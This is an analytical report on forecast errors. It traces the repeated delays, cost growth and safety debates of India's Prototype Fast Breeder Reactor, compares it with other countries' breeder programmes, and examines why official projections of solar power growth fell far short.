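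The shortest-range forecasts were the worst. In August 2014 the minister gave September 2014 as the approved date for first criticality, but the reactor reached it more than eleven years later. In December 2017 IGCAR's director promised commissioning in two months. Some officials stopped giving dates. In October 2020 the director said only that the reactor was in the final stages of commissioning.

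The table mixes milestones, as the officials did, which causes some apparent contradictions. Nuclear Engineering International's 2017 report gives October 2017 as the new date for first criticality, with commissioning to follow in 2018, although the minister had told parliament two months earlier that the reactor would be "fully functional" by October. Ramana and Sharma campaign against the breeder programme and call their list incomplete. Someone more sympathetic to the programme might have found a few more cautious statements. But many of the listed statements are answers to parliament, and no date given for criticality or commissioning was met before 2026.

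Along with the September 2014 date, the minister reported that the project had reached 97.6 per cent "overall physical progress" by the end of June 2014. That took less than ten years. The last 2.4 per cent took almost twelve, because the percentage measured how much had been installed, not whether it would work with hot sodium running through it.

### What happened in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The ceremony that Prime Minister Modi attended at the PFBR on 4 March 2024 marked the loading of a single control rod. It probably gave rise to the claim that India commissioned the reactor that year, which is false. Nuclear Engineering International later reported that Modi had seen the first fuel assemblies loaded, but BHAVINI had sought clearance in 2023 to load the fuel last. According to The Wire, the crew would first load twelve control and safety rods, then 114 blanket assemblies, then the 181 fuel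 assemblies.

The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) cleared the blanket assemblies on 10 April. In July its board met at Kalpakkam and authorised fuel loading, the first attempt at criticality, and low-power experiments, according to AERB's *e-Newsletter* (2024). World Nuclear News' *Indian regulator approves FBR fuel loading* (2024) reported that the regulator's statement was dated 27 July and released three days later. The authorisation is another event that people mistake for commissioning, but it only allowed this work to begin.

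BHAVINI could not use the permit because, in trials of the fuel-handling machinery, the pot that carries assemblies into the reactor stopped above its proper position. Sodium is opaque, so the engineers had to use ultrasound to find out why. In four to five months, they worked around the problem by designing and building a flask that lowered fresh fuel straight down through a different port, and they tested it on a full-scale mock-up. The Wire places the fault after the July 2024 permit, while Ajit Kumar Mohanty, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, dated it to March. Either way, the permit expired after a year with no fuel in the core.

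BHAVINI applied again on 11 August 2025, and the regulator approved the new method on 16 October. Loading began that week. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Fast Breeder Reactor Project* (2025), a parliamentary answer by the minister on 10 December, reported that the crew was still loading a batch of 37 assemblies, 28 of them fuel. The crew must therefore have loaded most of the 181 fuel assemblies over the following four months, at more than one a day. The chain reaction began on 6 April 2026, within the six months that Mohanty had forecast when loading started.

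The Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026), issued the next day, described the reactor as "built & commissioned" by BHAVINI, but it was still some way from regular service, which is what "commissioned" ordinarily means. By late October the low-power physics experiments were complete, according to News Today's *BHAVINI celebrates Formation Day* (2026). Those experiments come before the reactor raises its power in steps, and there was still no report of any electricity reaching the grid.

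BHAVINI had planned to begin supplying power in December 2026, but in May it complained to the regional grid committee that two 230-kilovolt lines to the Kancheepuram substation were live at its own end and out of service at the other. The state's grid operator blamed unresolved commercial issues. The lines mattered for safety as well as for selling electricity, because a nuclear plant's safety systems need reliable power from outside. A parliamentary answer gives March 2027 as the commissioning date and September 2010 as the original date. If the reactor meets the new date, it will be sixteen and a half years late.

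### Cost and the fuel-cycle plant

The government approved the PFBR in 2003 at 3,492 crore rupees. It raised this to 5,677 crore in April 2012, nearly three years after BHAVINI had asked for the increase, and in November 2019 a minister told parliament that the figure was rising to 6,840 crore. In August 2025 the Atomic Energy Commission set it at 8,181 crore, 2.3 times the original. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the rise. The parliamentary answer of 2026 describes the cost as "under revision" again.

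The PFBR also needs a separate plant to reprocess its used fuel and recover the plutonium it breeds. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a parliamentary committee noted in 2026 that this plant, originally due in 2014, should be ready in December 2029. Nuclear Engineering International, citing documents on the DAE's website, gives December 2027. On the committee's date, the plant would be fifteen years late, a delay similar to the reactor's. This has had little effect so far, because there is no used fuel to reprocess until the PFBR has run for a while. After that, the delay will matter, because the programme needs the plant to start new breeders on plutonium from old ones.

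### Why it took so long

Ramana and Sharma point out that the official explanations for the delay changed over the years. The first was the tsunami of December 2004, which struck the site two months after construction began. Officials said it cost them about a year, and it forced the designers to reassess how well the site could protect the plant. Even if that estimate is right, the tsunami accounts for only about one year of a delay of more than fifteen.

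BHAVINI's management gave the national auditor a longer list of causes, including late government sanctions, more expensive materials and labour, and design changes. The auditor accepted these and added BHAVINI's own slow purchasing. It examined 131 of the company's 4,647 purchase orders, and these 131 accounted for most of the money spent. The company had placed 100 of them late, typically by about five months and in one case by three years. In the 25 deliveries the auditor checked, the parts arrived 5 to 55 months late. BHAVINI had set no time limits for placing orders or for delivery, and it had handed nearly all its large orders to the Nuclear Power Corporation.

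The management replied that first-of-a-kind parts take long technical discussions and that few Indian firms could make them. This fairly answers part of the criticism, because the auditor's standard for a late order, 60 to 180 days depending on the type of tender, came from a uranium-mining company's purchase manual, and a reactor pump is harder to buy than mining equipment. But 55 months is a long time to wait for a part in a project with a seven-year schedule, and the auditor reasonably argued that a company building the country's first large breeder should have had some idea of how long its orders would take.

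The equipment was difficult to build. The main vessel is almost 13 metres across and holds 1,150 tonnes of sodium along with the core, the pumps and the heat exchangers. India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and trade bans blocked many foreign components, so Indian companies made the pumps and steam generators for the first time, from steel that had to withstand forty years in sodium. In August 2025 the minister was still blaming "first-of-a-kind technological issues", as World Nuclear News reported. Ramana and Sharma ask whether nobody knew the reactor was the first of its kind when the project started. Novelty explains why the work was slow, but it can't excuse the schedule, because the planners knew the reactor was new when they wrote the schedule.

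Sodium caused some of the longest interruptions. Pumps had problems during commissioning, and in November 2019 the operators were draining sodium they had already loaded. The reactor could not start until they had put it back and run the pumps successfully. The heat exchangers, which pass heat from the reactor's sodium to a second sodium circuit, leaked occasionally.

Fuel was another cause of the delay, though the DAE has said little about it. Officials told parliament in August 2013 that they had allocated fuel for criticality in September 2014. But in October 2015 the head of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre announced that 90 per cent of the fuel pins were ready, and the first core was not complete until 2016. A full core contains more than 39,000 pins, and Nuclear Engineering International reports persistent difficulties in making the mixed plutonium and uranium oxide inside them. So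 the reactor probably could not have started on schedule in 2014 even if its pumps had worked perfectly. Ramana and Sharma wonder whether the DAE had put some of the plutonium to other uses, which in India would mean weapons, but concede that the public will probably never know.

Officials also blamed regulation and their own caution. After the Fukushima accident of 2011 the designers had to meet additional safety requirements, and in 2017 the DAE's secretary, Sekhar Basu, told a parliamentary panel that the policy was to be "slow and steady, but sure". It is hard to tell how much time this took in the earlier years, but public dates show that the regulator was not the main obstacle in 2024 and 2025. The regulator reviewed an entirely new way of loading fuel in about nine weeks, whereas BHAVINI had been without a working method for most of a year after the old one failed.

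The government has ruled out only one cause, a shortage of money. It told parliament in 2015 that there had been no financial constraints, and more recent figures also suggest this. In the five financial years to March 2026, the government released 1,700 crore rupees of equity for the PFBR, and the project used 1,600 crore of it.

These causes came one after another, which may be why the promised date kept moving back. A pump can't fail in hot sodium until the reactor contains hot sodium, and the fuel machine could not jam until the crew tried it. An engineer who estimates only the time needed to fix the current fault will say about a year, and will say it again when the next fault appears. Ramana and Sharma argue more harshly that the officials were either untruthful or incompetent, and some of the two-month promises do look like one or the other. A department that needs its budget renewed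 also has an incentive to say it is nearly finished.

The project's final stage supports the engineering explanation, at least in part. In 2025 the same department, with the same reasons to sound optimistic, gave a date for first criticality eleven months ahead and missed it by six days. The short lead time alone can't explain this accuracy, since officials had missed by years on dates one and two months away. By October 2025 the remaining work was mostly repetitive, with 181 assemblies to lower using a tested flask, at roughly a day each. The April 2025 forecast is harder to explain this way, because BHAVINI had not yet applied to use the new method, and luck may have played a part.

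### Whether India should have carried on

The DAE's main argument for breeders is fuel supply. An unnamed official told the sociologist Catherine Mei Ling Wong that India had little uranium and that foreigners might one day refuse to sell it any, so "you have to have a fast reactor at any cost". The department adds that Indian industry learned through the PFBR to make almost 90 per cent of its equipment, and that the reactor's behaviour at first criticality closely matched IGCAR's calculations, according to a parliamentary answer reprinted by Aviation Defence Universe (2026). A scientist on the project told The Wire that the team had found problems at practically every step and had learned from each. If that is right, the next breeder should be finished faster, but the government can find out only by building one.

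Ramana and Sharma argued in 2021 that India should abandon breeders altogether. Germany had built one at Kalkar, given up on running it and let the site become an amusement park, and they suggested that India might consider the same. Their first argument was cost. Ramana calculated that the PFBR's electricity would be 80 per cent more expensive than that from India's heavy-water reactors, even at the original construction cost and with the plant producing 80 per cent of its maximum output, which no breeder had achieved. At 50 per cent of maximum output, closer to the record elsewhere, it would be 139 per cent more expensive. The DAE replies that later breeders will be cheaper. Ramana expects the savings to make them less safe.

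The safety objection concerns accidents in which part of the core melts and slumps together. The fuel in a fast reactor is not in its most reactive arrangement, so slumping can speed up the chain reaction, melt more fuel and end in an explosion. In the PFBR, bubbles in the sodium also speed up the chain reaction. The DAE calculates that the worst such accident would release 100 megajoules of mechanical energy and raise the pressure in the containment building by 20 kilopascals, just under the 25 it can withstand. The corresponding estimate for Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor, which had half the heat output, was 600 to 1,000 megajoules.

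Ramana attributes the low Indian figure to the assumptions that only part of the core takes part in the accident and that just 1 per cent of the heat becomes mechanical energy. If the fuel rearranges itself faster, at a rate Ramana considers a reasonable benchmark, the accident releases 650 megajoules and produces a pressure of about 40 kilopascals, well beyond the building's limit. British experiments with molten core material suggested that 4 per cent of the heat might become mechanical energy, which would make the accident more severe. The regulator has cleared the reactor after its own review. The disagreement is over how bad an accident the building should be able to survive, and a few years of running without an accident would not settle it.

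The fuel argument has weakened since the DAE first made it. The department used to put India's reserves at roughly 60,000 tonnes of uranium. By August 2026 its exploration arm had found 442,800 tonnes of uranium oxide in the ground. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of that ore may never be worth mining, but the increase is large enough to support Ramana's view that India's uranium stock was never fixed. The argument for breeders as insurance against an import ban still holds, but it is weaker than it was.

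India may have had another reason to persist, which a comparison of electricity prices leaves out. During 2006 negotiations over a nuclear agreement with the United States, Kakodkar, then head of the DAE, refused to place the breeders under international inspection because it was "not in our strategic interest". Ramana and Sharma take this as a reference to weapons, since the PFBR can make many times as much weapon-grade plutonium as Dhruva, India's main source. The DAE does not give this as a reason for the project. If weapons were a reason, that would help explain why India kept going through delays that might have ended a purely commercial project, and so why the PFBR has a start date at all.

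On the schedule alone, the critics' forecasts were better than the builders'. When the official date was October 2022, Ramana and Sharma wrote that there was good reason to expect further delay, and that one of the many announcements would eventually come true. Both predictions were correct. The two had no access to the pumps or the fuel plant and reasoned from the record of earlier promises.

The government did not take their advice to stop, but it now expects much less from breeders than it once did. Officials told a parliamentary committee in 2025 that BHAVINI would contribute 3.8 gigawatts of breeders to the 100 gigawatts planned for 2047. The DAE had earlier projected 260 gigawatts of breeders by 2052.

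## Breeder programmes in Japan, the United States, France and Russia

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany and Japan all started national breeder programmes in the first decades of the nuclear age, mostly because they feared a shortage of cheap uranium. None of them has a commercial fleet, but India took unusually long to finish a single large reactor, as the table shows. The load factor is the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it would generate running continuously at full power.

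| Reactor | Country | Construction began | First criticality | Years taken | Lifetime load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Fast Reactor | Britain | January 1966 | March 1974 | 8.2 | 21% |
| Phénix | France | November 1968 | August 1973 | 4.8 | 34–45% |
| BN-600 | Soviet Union | January 1969 | February 1980 | 11.2 | 76% to 2024 |
| Superphénix | France | December 1976 | September 1985 | 8.7 | 6.6% |
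| BN-800 | Russia | July 2006 (first begun 1984) | June 2014 | 7.9 | 67% to 2024 |
| PFBR | India | October 2004 | April 2026 | 21.5 | None yet |

The Russian load factors come from the *BELOYARSK 3* and *beloyarsk 4* pages of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Cochran and colleagues supply the dates for the first four reactors and much of the history that follows. They are critics of breeders, which matters little for the dates, taken from the IAEA's database, but more for their account of why the programmes ended. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote their chapter on Russia, does not share their pessimism about the future of breeders.

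### Japan's moving date

Japan's Atomic Energy Commission chose the breeder as its preferred reactor in 1956, and the government has since repeatedly postponed its expected date for commercial breeders.

| Year of plan | Commercial breeders expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1970s | 14–23 |
| 1967 | 1980s | 13–22 |
| 1987 | 2020–2030 | 33–43 |
| 2000 | 2030 or later | At least 30 |
| 2006 | About 2050 | About 44 |

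Japan's official date for the breeder slipped by 80 years between 1956 and 2006, so the expected wait became two or three times as long. The official dates for the PFBR, by contrast, stayed about a year away. Japan's plans also reduced the breeder's role, which in 1956 was to be a main source of power. By 1987 the commission had given that role to ordinary light-water reactors for the foreseeable future, and in 2000 it called the breeder one of several possible options.

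The nearer milestones went better. The 1967 plan called for an experimental reactor in the 1970s, and Joyo started up in 1977. The next step was Monju, a 280-megawatt prototype that first went critical in 1994. On 8 December 1995, vibration broke a temperature sensor in one of its sodium pipes. Sodium leaked out and burned, melting steel structures in the room. Nobody was hurt, and the leaked sodium was not radioactive.

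The state corporation that ran Monju then covered up the accident, and the resulting public anger and lawsuits delayed the reactor far longer than a broken sensor normally would have. The corporation got a new licence in December 2002, lost it in court a month later and won it back in the Supreme Court in May 2005. It planned to restart the reactor in October 2008, but Monju was still shut down in January 2010. In October 2016, according to Ramana, the science ministry announced that it would start dismantling Monju in 2020. Japan's utilities had already dropped a 660-megawatt successor in the late 1990s, and the government did not meet its 2006 goal of a demonstration breeder by 2025.

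Japan has still not formally abandoned breeder reactors. According to the industry association JAIF, a December 2016 policy keeps the planned sequence of experimental, prototype, demonstration and commercial reactors, with a horizon of several decades. Under that policy, Japan relies on Joyo and foreign plants for the knowledge that Monju was meant to provide.

Tatsujiro Suzuki, who wrote the chapter on Japan for Cochran and colleagues, attributes this persistence mainly to institutions. A special law created the corporation to develop breeders, and towns that accept nuclear plants receive large annual payments. Used fuel is filling the storage pools at Japan's power stations, and sending it for reprocessing is easier to justify if breeders will one day need the plutonium. These reasons have nothing to do with when breeders will work, so the 2050 date is weak evidence of what anyone in the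 government expected. Spending may be a better guide. The breeder's share of Japan's nuclear research budget fell from 35 per cent in the early 1970s to under 10 per cent by 1996, though part of the early peak was the cost of building Joyo.

### The United States and Clinch River

The first reactor to generate electricity was a breeder, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I in Idaho, which lit four light bulbs in December 1951. Five years later Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, gave up on sodium-cooled reactors for submarines, calling them "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. The first commercial attempt, Fermi 1 near Detroit, went critical in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and two fuel assemblies melted. Repairs took about four years. The plant ran at a load factor of 3.4 per cent in 1971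 and closed in 1972.

The government still expanded its plans. In a 1969 cost-benefit study, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) assumed that commercial breeders would arrive in 1984. In June 1971, President Richard Nixon committed the country to demonstrating a breeder by 1980. Nixon's date was a target, while the AEC's was closer to a forecast. But the AEC used its date to justify the programme's budget, so it had little reason to choose a later one.

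The first step was the Fast Flux Test Facility, a reactor for testing fuel. Congress authorised it in 1967, when the AEC expected full power in early 1974. It went critical in 1980 and began work as a test facility in 1982, which gives a stretch factor of a little over 2. A 350-megawatt demonstration plant was to follow at Clinch River in Tennessee. In September 1972 the AEC told Congress that it would cost $699 million and start operating in 1979. By 1974 the estimate was $1.7 billion. By September 1983 the project had spent that much and the estimate had passed $4 billion. The electricity companies' contribution was only $340 million, so the government would have had to pay almost all the rest.

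Politics also delayed the plant. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium that India had separated, with American help, for its breeder programme. In response, Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter turned against commercial reprocessing, and in 1977 Carter suspended Clinch River's licensing. Congress kept funding the project, so it bought components and stored them. Ronald Reagan restarted the licensing in 1981. By the end of 1982, the design was mostly complete and most of the components had arrived or were on order. Congress stopped the funding in October 1983, and American breeder development essentially ended then.

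The case for the American programme rested on a forecast of demand. In 1974 the AEC projected that the United States would have about 2,000 GW of nuclear capacity by 2008, but the actual figure was about 100 GW. The projected reactors would have generated four times as much electricity as the whole country used in 2008. The AEC believed that American uranium could support less than 1,000 GW of light-water reactors, so growth on the projected scale would require breeders. It also assumed that within fifteen years breeders would cost no more to build than light-water reactors. By 1977 the official estimate was that they would always cost 25 to 75 per cent more.

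### France and Britain

France built its 250-megawatt Phénix breeder quickly, going from the start of construction to first criticality in under five years. The reactor joined the grid in December 1973 and had a load factor of 71.5 per cent in its first full year, according to the World Nuclear Association. It ran well until the end of the 1980s, when its reactivity changed suddenly several times and nobody could explain why. It was shut down for most of 1991 to 1994, later ran at reduced power, and closed in 2009. France also used it to make plutonium for weapons.

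In December 1976, the month construction of Superphénix began, André Giraud, the head of the French atomic energy commission, forecast 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000, 20 of them in France. He forecast 2,766 for 2025. No breeder the size of Superphénix was running anywhere in 2000 or 2025.

Superphénix, at 1,200 megawatts, started up less than nine years after construction began, a respectable time for the largest breeder anyone had built. Its troubles came afterwards. In May 1987 the operators found a serious sodium leak in the tank used to move fuel in and out of the reactor. They could not repair it, and needed ten months to devise another way of loading fuel and thirteen more to get it approved. The engineering contractor had laid off more than half its staff at the end of 1985 and moved its remaining teams from Paris to Lyon. Many experts left during the move, and the specialist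 who ran the tank's database had gone by the time the leak was found. In 1990 air leaked into the sodium, and that December the roof of the turbine hall collapsed under snow. In 1991 a court annulled the reactor's permission to restart, and it did not get a new licence until 1994.

The French government decided in 1997 to close Superphénix, after the Green Party, which had put the closure at the top of its election platform, joined the ruling coalition. Almost half of the electricity the reactor ever produced came in 1996, its last year of operation, so it may have been recovering. Superphénix would count as a success if scored by first criticality, but it was close to a total failure as a power station.

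Britain's record was closer to India's. In 1960 its Atomic Energy Authority suggested that a prototype might operate in about 1967. The Prototype Fast Reactor first went critical in 1974, after 14 years instead of 7, for a stretch factor of 2. It closed in 1994. In 1963 a parliamentary committee reported that the first commercial breeder station would not be working before 1975, and Britain never built one.

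### Russia and China

The Soviet BN-600 is the strongest counterexample to the view that breeders can't run reliably. It had 27 sodium leaks by 1997, 14 of which caused fires, yet its lifetime load factor is better than any other large breeder's. After a big sodium fire at an earlier reactor, the BN-350, the designers put the BN-600's steam generators in separate bunkers and added a spare, so that the crew could repair one while the plant kept running. Cochran and colleagues attribute the good record to the operators' willingness to keep going despite the fires. Pshakin stresses that the crew put the fires out without casualties and repaired the damage. Both are probably right. But the BN-600 has burned enriched uranium for most of its life, so its record shows that a sodium-cooled power station can run steadily, not that the plutonium cycle breeders were meant for works.

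Soviet planners were no better than others at forecasting the size of the nuclear programme as a whole. According to Pshakin, the Soviet Union planned 12 GW of new capacity for 1966–75 and built 4 GW, then planned 67 GW for 1981–90 and built 25 GW.

The BN-800 is harder to score. Work began in 1984 with start-up planned for 1992, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 halted construction, and the Soviet collapse left no money to resume it. The reactor went critical in June 2014, about 22 years late, with a stretch factor of 3.8. But the World Nuclear Association dates the start of construction to 2006, which makes the construction time just under eight years, about what the planners had allowed in 1984. Using only the later date would therefore show no delay. An analyst listing breeder projects in 1998 would have recorded this one as abandoned. The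 reactor also took nearly eighteen months to go from first criticality to grid connection, much longer than the four older power breeders took.

Since September 2022 the BN-800 has run entirely on fuel made with recycled plutonium. In November 2026 its operators loaded an experimental assembly whose plutonium had already been through a breeder once, according to World Nuclear News' *Twice-recycled fuel loaded into BN-800 fast neutron reactor* (2026). Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said this proved the viability of a closed fuel cycle, but one newly loaded assembly is weak evidence for that claim.

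The planned operating date for the next model, the BN-1200, has moved later and then earlier. An early plan had it operating in 2030, and *Construction of Russia's BN-1200 fast-neutron reactor delayed until 2030s* (Diakov and Podvig, 2019) relayed a newspaper report that 2036 was more likely. The target is now 2034, with the first concrete due by the end of 2027, according to *BN-1200 targeted for construction start in 2027* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Russia is also building the BREST-OD-300, which is cooled by molten lead because lead does not burn. Its builders were still pouring the turbine's foundation in October 2026 (*Key equipment installed in BREST-OD-300 turbine hall*, World Nuclear News, 2026).

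China has kept to its schedule for at least one reactor. It began building its first 600-megawatt breeder, the CFR-600, in 2017 and started trial operation in about June 2023. Work on a second unit at the same site began in December 2020, and observers then expected it to operate in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, concludes from Chinese sources that trial operation probably began that autumn. The government has not announced the start, and heat in the cooling water can't show whether the second unit is running because the two units share an outlet.

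China avoided one of India's problems, having to make tens of thousands of plutonium fuel pins, by buying fuel from abroad. The first CFR-600 started on highly enriched uranium from Russia, and an industry source told Zhang that the second did too. China has put off making plutonium fuel for these reactors, although it finished a demonstration plant for such fuel by November 2024. In August 2026 its National Energy Administration reported that the standard design of a 1,200-megawatt commercial breeder was complete, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (*中国商用钠冷快堆CFR1000完成标准设计*, 2026).

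### Why most of the programmes ended

The planners assumed that uranium was scarce, that breeders would soon compete on cost, that they would be as safe and reliable as light-water reactors, and that governments could keep plutonium from breeders out of weapons. All four assumptions were wrong, according to Cochran and colleagues, and the errors about uranium and cost harmed the programmes most.

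Uranium at $130 a kilogram adds about 0.3 US cents to a kilowatt-hour, roughly 5 per cent of the cost of power from a new light-water reactor. By 2010 few people disputed that a breeder would cost at least 25 per cent more to build than a light-water reactor, and that difference alone adds about 1.3 cents. Other things being equal, a breeder would break even only if uranium cost about $560 a kilogram, more than four times the $130 above. Apart from two price peaks, uranium cost less than $50 a kilogram between 1970 and 2009.

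Pshakin believes that decades of Soviet research solved most of the technical problems, but agrees on much of the economics. The BN-800 would cost about 40 per cent more per kilowatt than a standard Russian light-water reactor, according to the estimate in Pshakin's chapter. Pshakin adds that estimates of Soviet uranium rose sharply after big discoveries in Kazakhstan.

Uranium remained plentiful because demand grew slowly. In 1974 the IAEA forecast up to 4,450 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. Each gigawatt uses about 180 tonnes of uranium a year, so that fleet would have needed about 800,000 tonnes annually. At that rate, the 5.5 million tonnes known in 2007 to be recoverable at up to $130 a kilogram would have lasted about seven years. The actual fleet in 2007 was about 370 GW, and the same uranium would last it about eighty years. Seven years is too low an estimate, because such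 a large fleet would have pushed prospectors to look harder. Even so, breeders were a sensible goal given the 1974 forecast.

This failure differs from a delay. When a project is only late, somebody still wants the result, and a forecaster can correct the date by allowing a longer wait. India's early capacity targets had stretch factors of about 2.6. Applying that factor to the AEC's fifteen-year wait for commercial breeders moves the date from 1984 to 2008, when the United States had no breeder under construction and little prospect of one. No multiplier would have corrected the forecast, because the country no longer needed commercial breeders. The AEC would have needed a separate estimate of the chance that demand for them would disappear.

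Each of the two failures can also cause the other. Clinch River's delays raised its cost, and the uranium argument for it collapsed in the meantime. If the plant had opened in 1979, when uranium was expensive, Congress might have paid for a second one. A stalled project can also be revived, as Russia's BN-800 was after twenty years. Clinch River remains a censored case, although its engineers might well have finished it within a few years if Congress had kept paying.

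Signs that a forecast's premise is failing can appear well before the forecast date. By 1977, Carter's advisers were saying that the AEC had greatly exaggerated future nuclear growth. Builders around the world started work on 40 reactors in 1975 but only 13 in 1985, the year Superphénix first went critical. By then the price of uranium had fallen from $40 a pound to $15. An observer who followed only the construction of Superphénix would have thought that breeders were arriving.

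## Solar power, where the forecasts came too late

Most official projections greatly underestimated how fast solar power would spread. The longest record of those projections is the World Energy Outlook, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Each edition presents several scenarios for the coming decades. The main one, called the New Policies Scenario until 2018 and the Stated Policies Scenario since, assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced.

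### Four editions and the outcomes

In 2010 the IEA projected that the world would have 180 GW of solar capacity in 2024. It had that much by January 2015, according to a study described in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. In 2012 the agency expected capacity to grow from 67 GW in 2011 to just over 600 GW in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035*. The world passed 600 GW in about 2020.

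The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2018* projected 2,433 GW of new solar capacity between 2018 and 2040, an average of 106 GW a year. In 2025 the world added more than 600 GW, bringing the total to about 2,800 GW, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. Only about 400 GW of that dates from before 2018, so the world added nearly as much in eight years as the IEA had projected for twenty-three. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that the 2019 *Outlook* raised the projection to 3,142 GW by 2040.

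The table measures each wait from the edition's publication in November to the end of the year given.

| Edition | Projection | Due | Reached | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total | 2024 | January 2015 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 600 GW in total | 2035 | About 2020 | 0.3 |
| 2018 | 2,433 GW of additions | 2040 | About the start of 2026 | 0.3 |
| 2019 | 3,142 GW in total | 2040 | Second half of 2026, at the 2025 pace | 0.3 |

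Solar took about a third of the projected time in every case. That is a slightly larger proportional error than in India's early nuclear targets, which had stretch factors of about 2.6. The errors in the four rows are not independent. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest data but hardly changed the trend after that. The 2015 edition projected that yearly additions would stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035, although analysts already expected a record of 55 to 60 GW in 2015. Officials at Kalpakkam made a similar error in the other direction, repeatedly postponing the date while keeping the projected wait at about a year.

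Estimates of solar capacity vary by source. For 2025, the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) counted 511 GW of additions and about 2,400 GW in total, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). The research group Ember counted 647 GW of additions, and the industry association SolarPower Europe 664 GW. The counts differ partly because some use the panels' rated output and others use the smaller amount of power that their equipment can feed into the grid. India's new panels in 2025 total 49 GW by the first measure and 37.7 GW by the second, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. Using IRENA's count would make the last two dates in the table about a year later and raise their stretch factors to just under 0.4.

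The IEA's 2025 edition projects additions averaging 540 GW a year until 2035 in one scenario and 650 GW in the other, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The lower figure is again below what the world has just built, but this time additions could plausibly fall. China accounts for more than half of all additions, and in June 2025 it replaced fixed prices for solar power with auctions. Developers rushed to finish before the change and slowed down afterwards. PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity* (2026) reports that SolarPower Europe expects global additions to drop in 2026.

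### The IEA's reply

In answers published with its *World Energy Outlook 2020*, the IEA wrote that none of its scenarios predicts the future. The main one shows where current policies would lead, without "a guessing game" about how those policies will change. The agency gave the example of China, which greatly strengthened its solar policies after 2007. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, had made the same argument to journalists in 2015, adding that the projections for wind and hydropower had been "on the dot" and that solar supplied only 0.1 per cent of the world's energy.

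The main scenario is a conditional forecast, and its condition was often not met. Down To Earth attributed the jump between the 2018 and 2019 editions to policy changes, including China's partial reversal of a subsidy cut. The agency forecast other things much better. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. They favour an energy system run entirely on renewables, so they had little reason to flatter the IEA.

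But policy changes can't explain the whole error. Governments cut support for solar as well as raising it, and the projections were still repeatedly too low. Birol also said that the agency's solar numbers were right in its scenario with strong climate policies, but the LUT researchers' figures suggest otherwise. In the 2022 edition's most ambitious scenario, a path to net-zero emissions by 2050, yearly solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world passed that in 2025, by SolarPower Europe's count, without adopting the policies the path assumed. The IEA had also underestimated how cheap solar power would become.

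### Learning rates

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright showed that the labour needed to build an aircraft frame fell by a fixed share each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found the same pattern in many products, and they call the share by which the cost falls the learning rate. In symbols, with w measuring how strongly cost responds to experience:

cost now = cost then × (total output now / total output then)^(−w)

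learning rate = 1 − 2^(−w)

The learning rate for solar panels has been about 20 per cent, which makes w about 0.32. If a panel costs $1.00 a watt when factories have produced 100 GW in total, it should cost 80 cents at 200 GW and 64 cents at 400 GW. The formula contains no dates, so how quickly the price falls depends on how quickly total output doubles. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by 44 per cent a year for thirty years. At that rate it doubles every 1.9 years, and a 20 per cent fall every 1.9 years is about 11 per cent a year. The cost of solar power actually fell by roughly 10 per cent a year.

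The formula also shows how a flat projection can seem reasonable. Suppose the world has 500 GW of panels and adds a steady 100 GW a year. The next doubling takes five years and the one after that takes ten, so the yearly fall in cost slows from about 4 per cent to about 2 per cent. With prices falling so slowly, there is no obvious reason for sales to grow, so the modeller sees nothing wrong with 100 GW a year. If sales do grow, the price drops faster and attracts more buyers. Way and colleagues add that many energy models limit how fast solar can expand, or set a floor on its cost. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors.

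The usual explanation for solar's speed is that its units are small and identical. A manufacturer that finds a cheaper way to make a panel can use it on the next million within months, while the DAE has to build a second large breeder to apply what it learned from the first. A crew can fit panels to a roof in days, and a large solar farm often takes about a year. Many companies make nearly interchangeable panels, so they have to pass most of their savings on to buyers. Small units also carry less financial risk for each buyer, as *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes. Pakistan added around 10 GW in 2025, almost all in small systems on and off the grid.

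### Trend models against experts

Way and colleagues turned Wright's formula into a forecasting method that gives a range of costs instead of a single figure. The range is wider for technologies with erratic past progress or a short record. In earlier tests, researchers made about 6,000 cost forecasts for 50 technologies, looking up to twenty years ahead from past dates and using only the data available at the time. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

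Way and colleagues compared 2,905 projections, made by nine teams of modellers, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6 per cent a year cuts the cost by about a quarter, while 15 per cent a year cuts it by four-fifths. The projections cover every scenario with available data, not only those with strong climate policies, so cautious assumptions about policy may explain part of the gap.

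When Way and colleagues tested their method on solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell inside its 95 per cent ranges. But the test gave the method the number of panels, turbines and batteries that were later built. A forecaster in 2010 did not have those numbers, and anyone predicting when solar power will reach a given price also has to forecast how many panels will be built.

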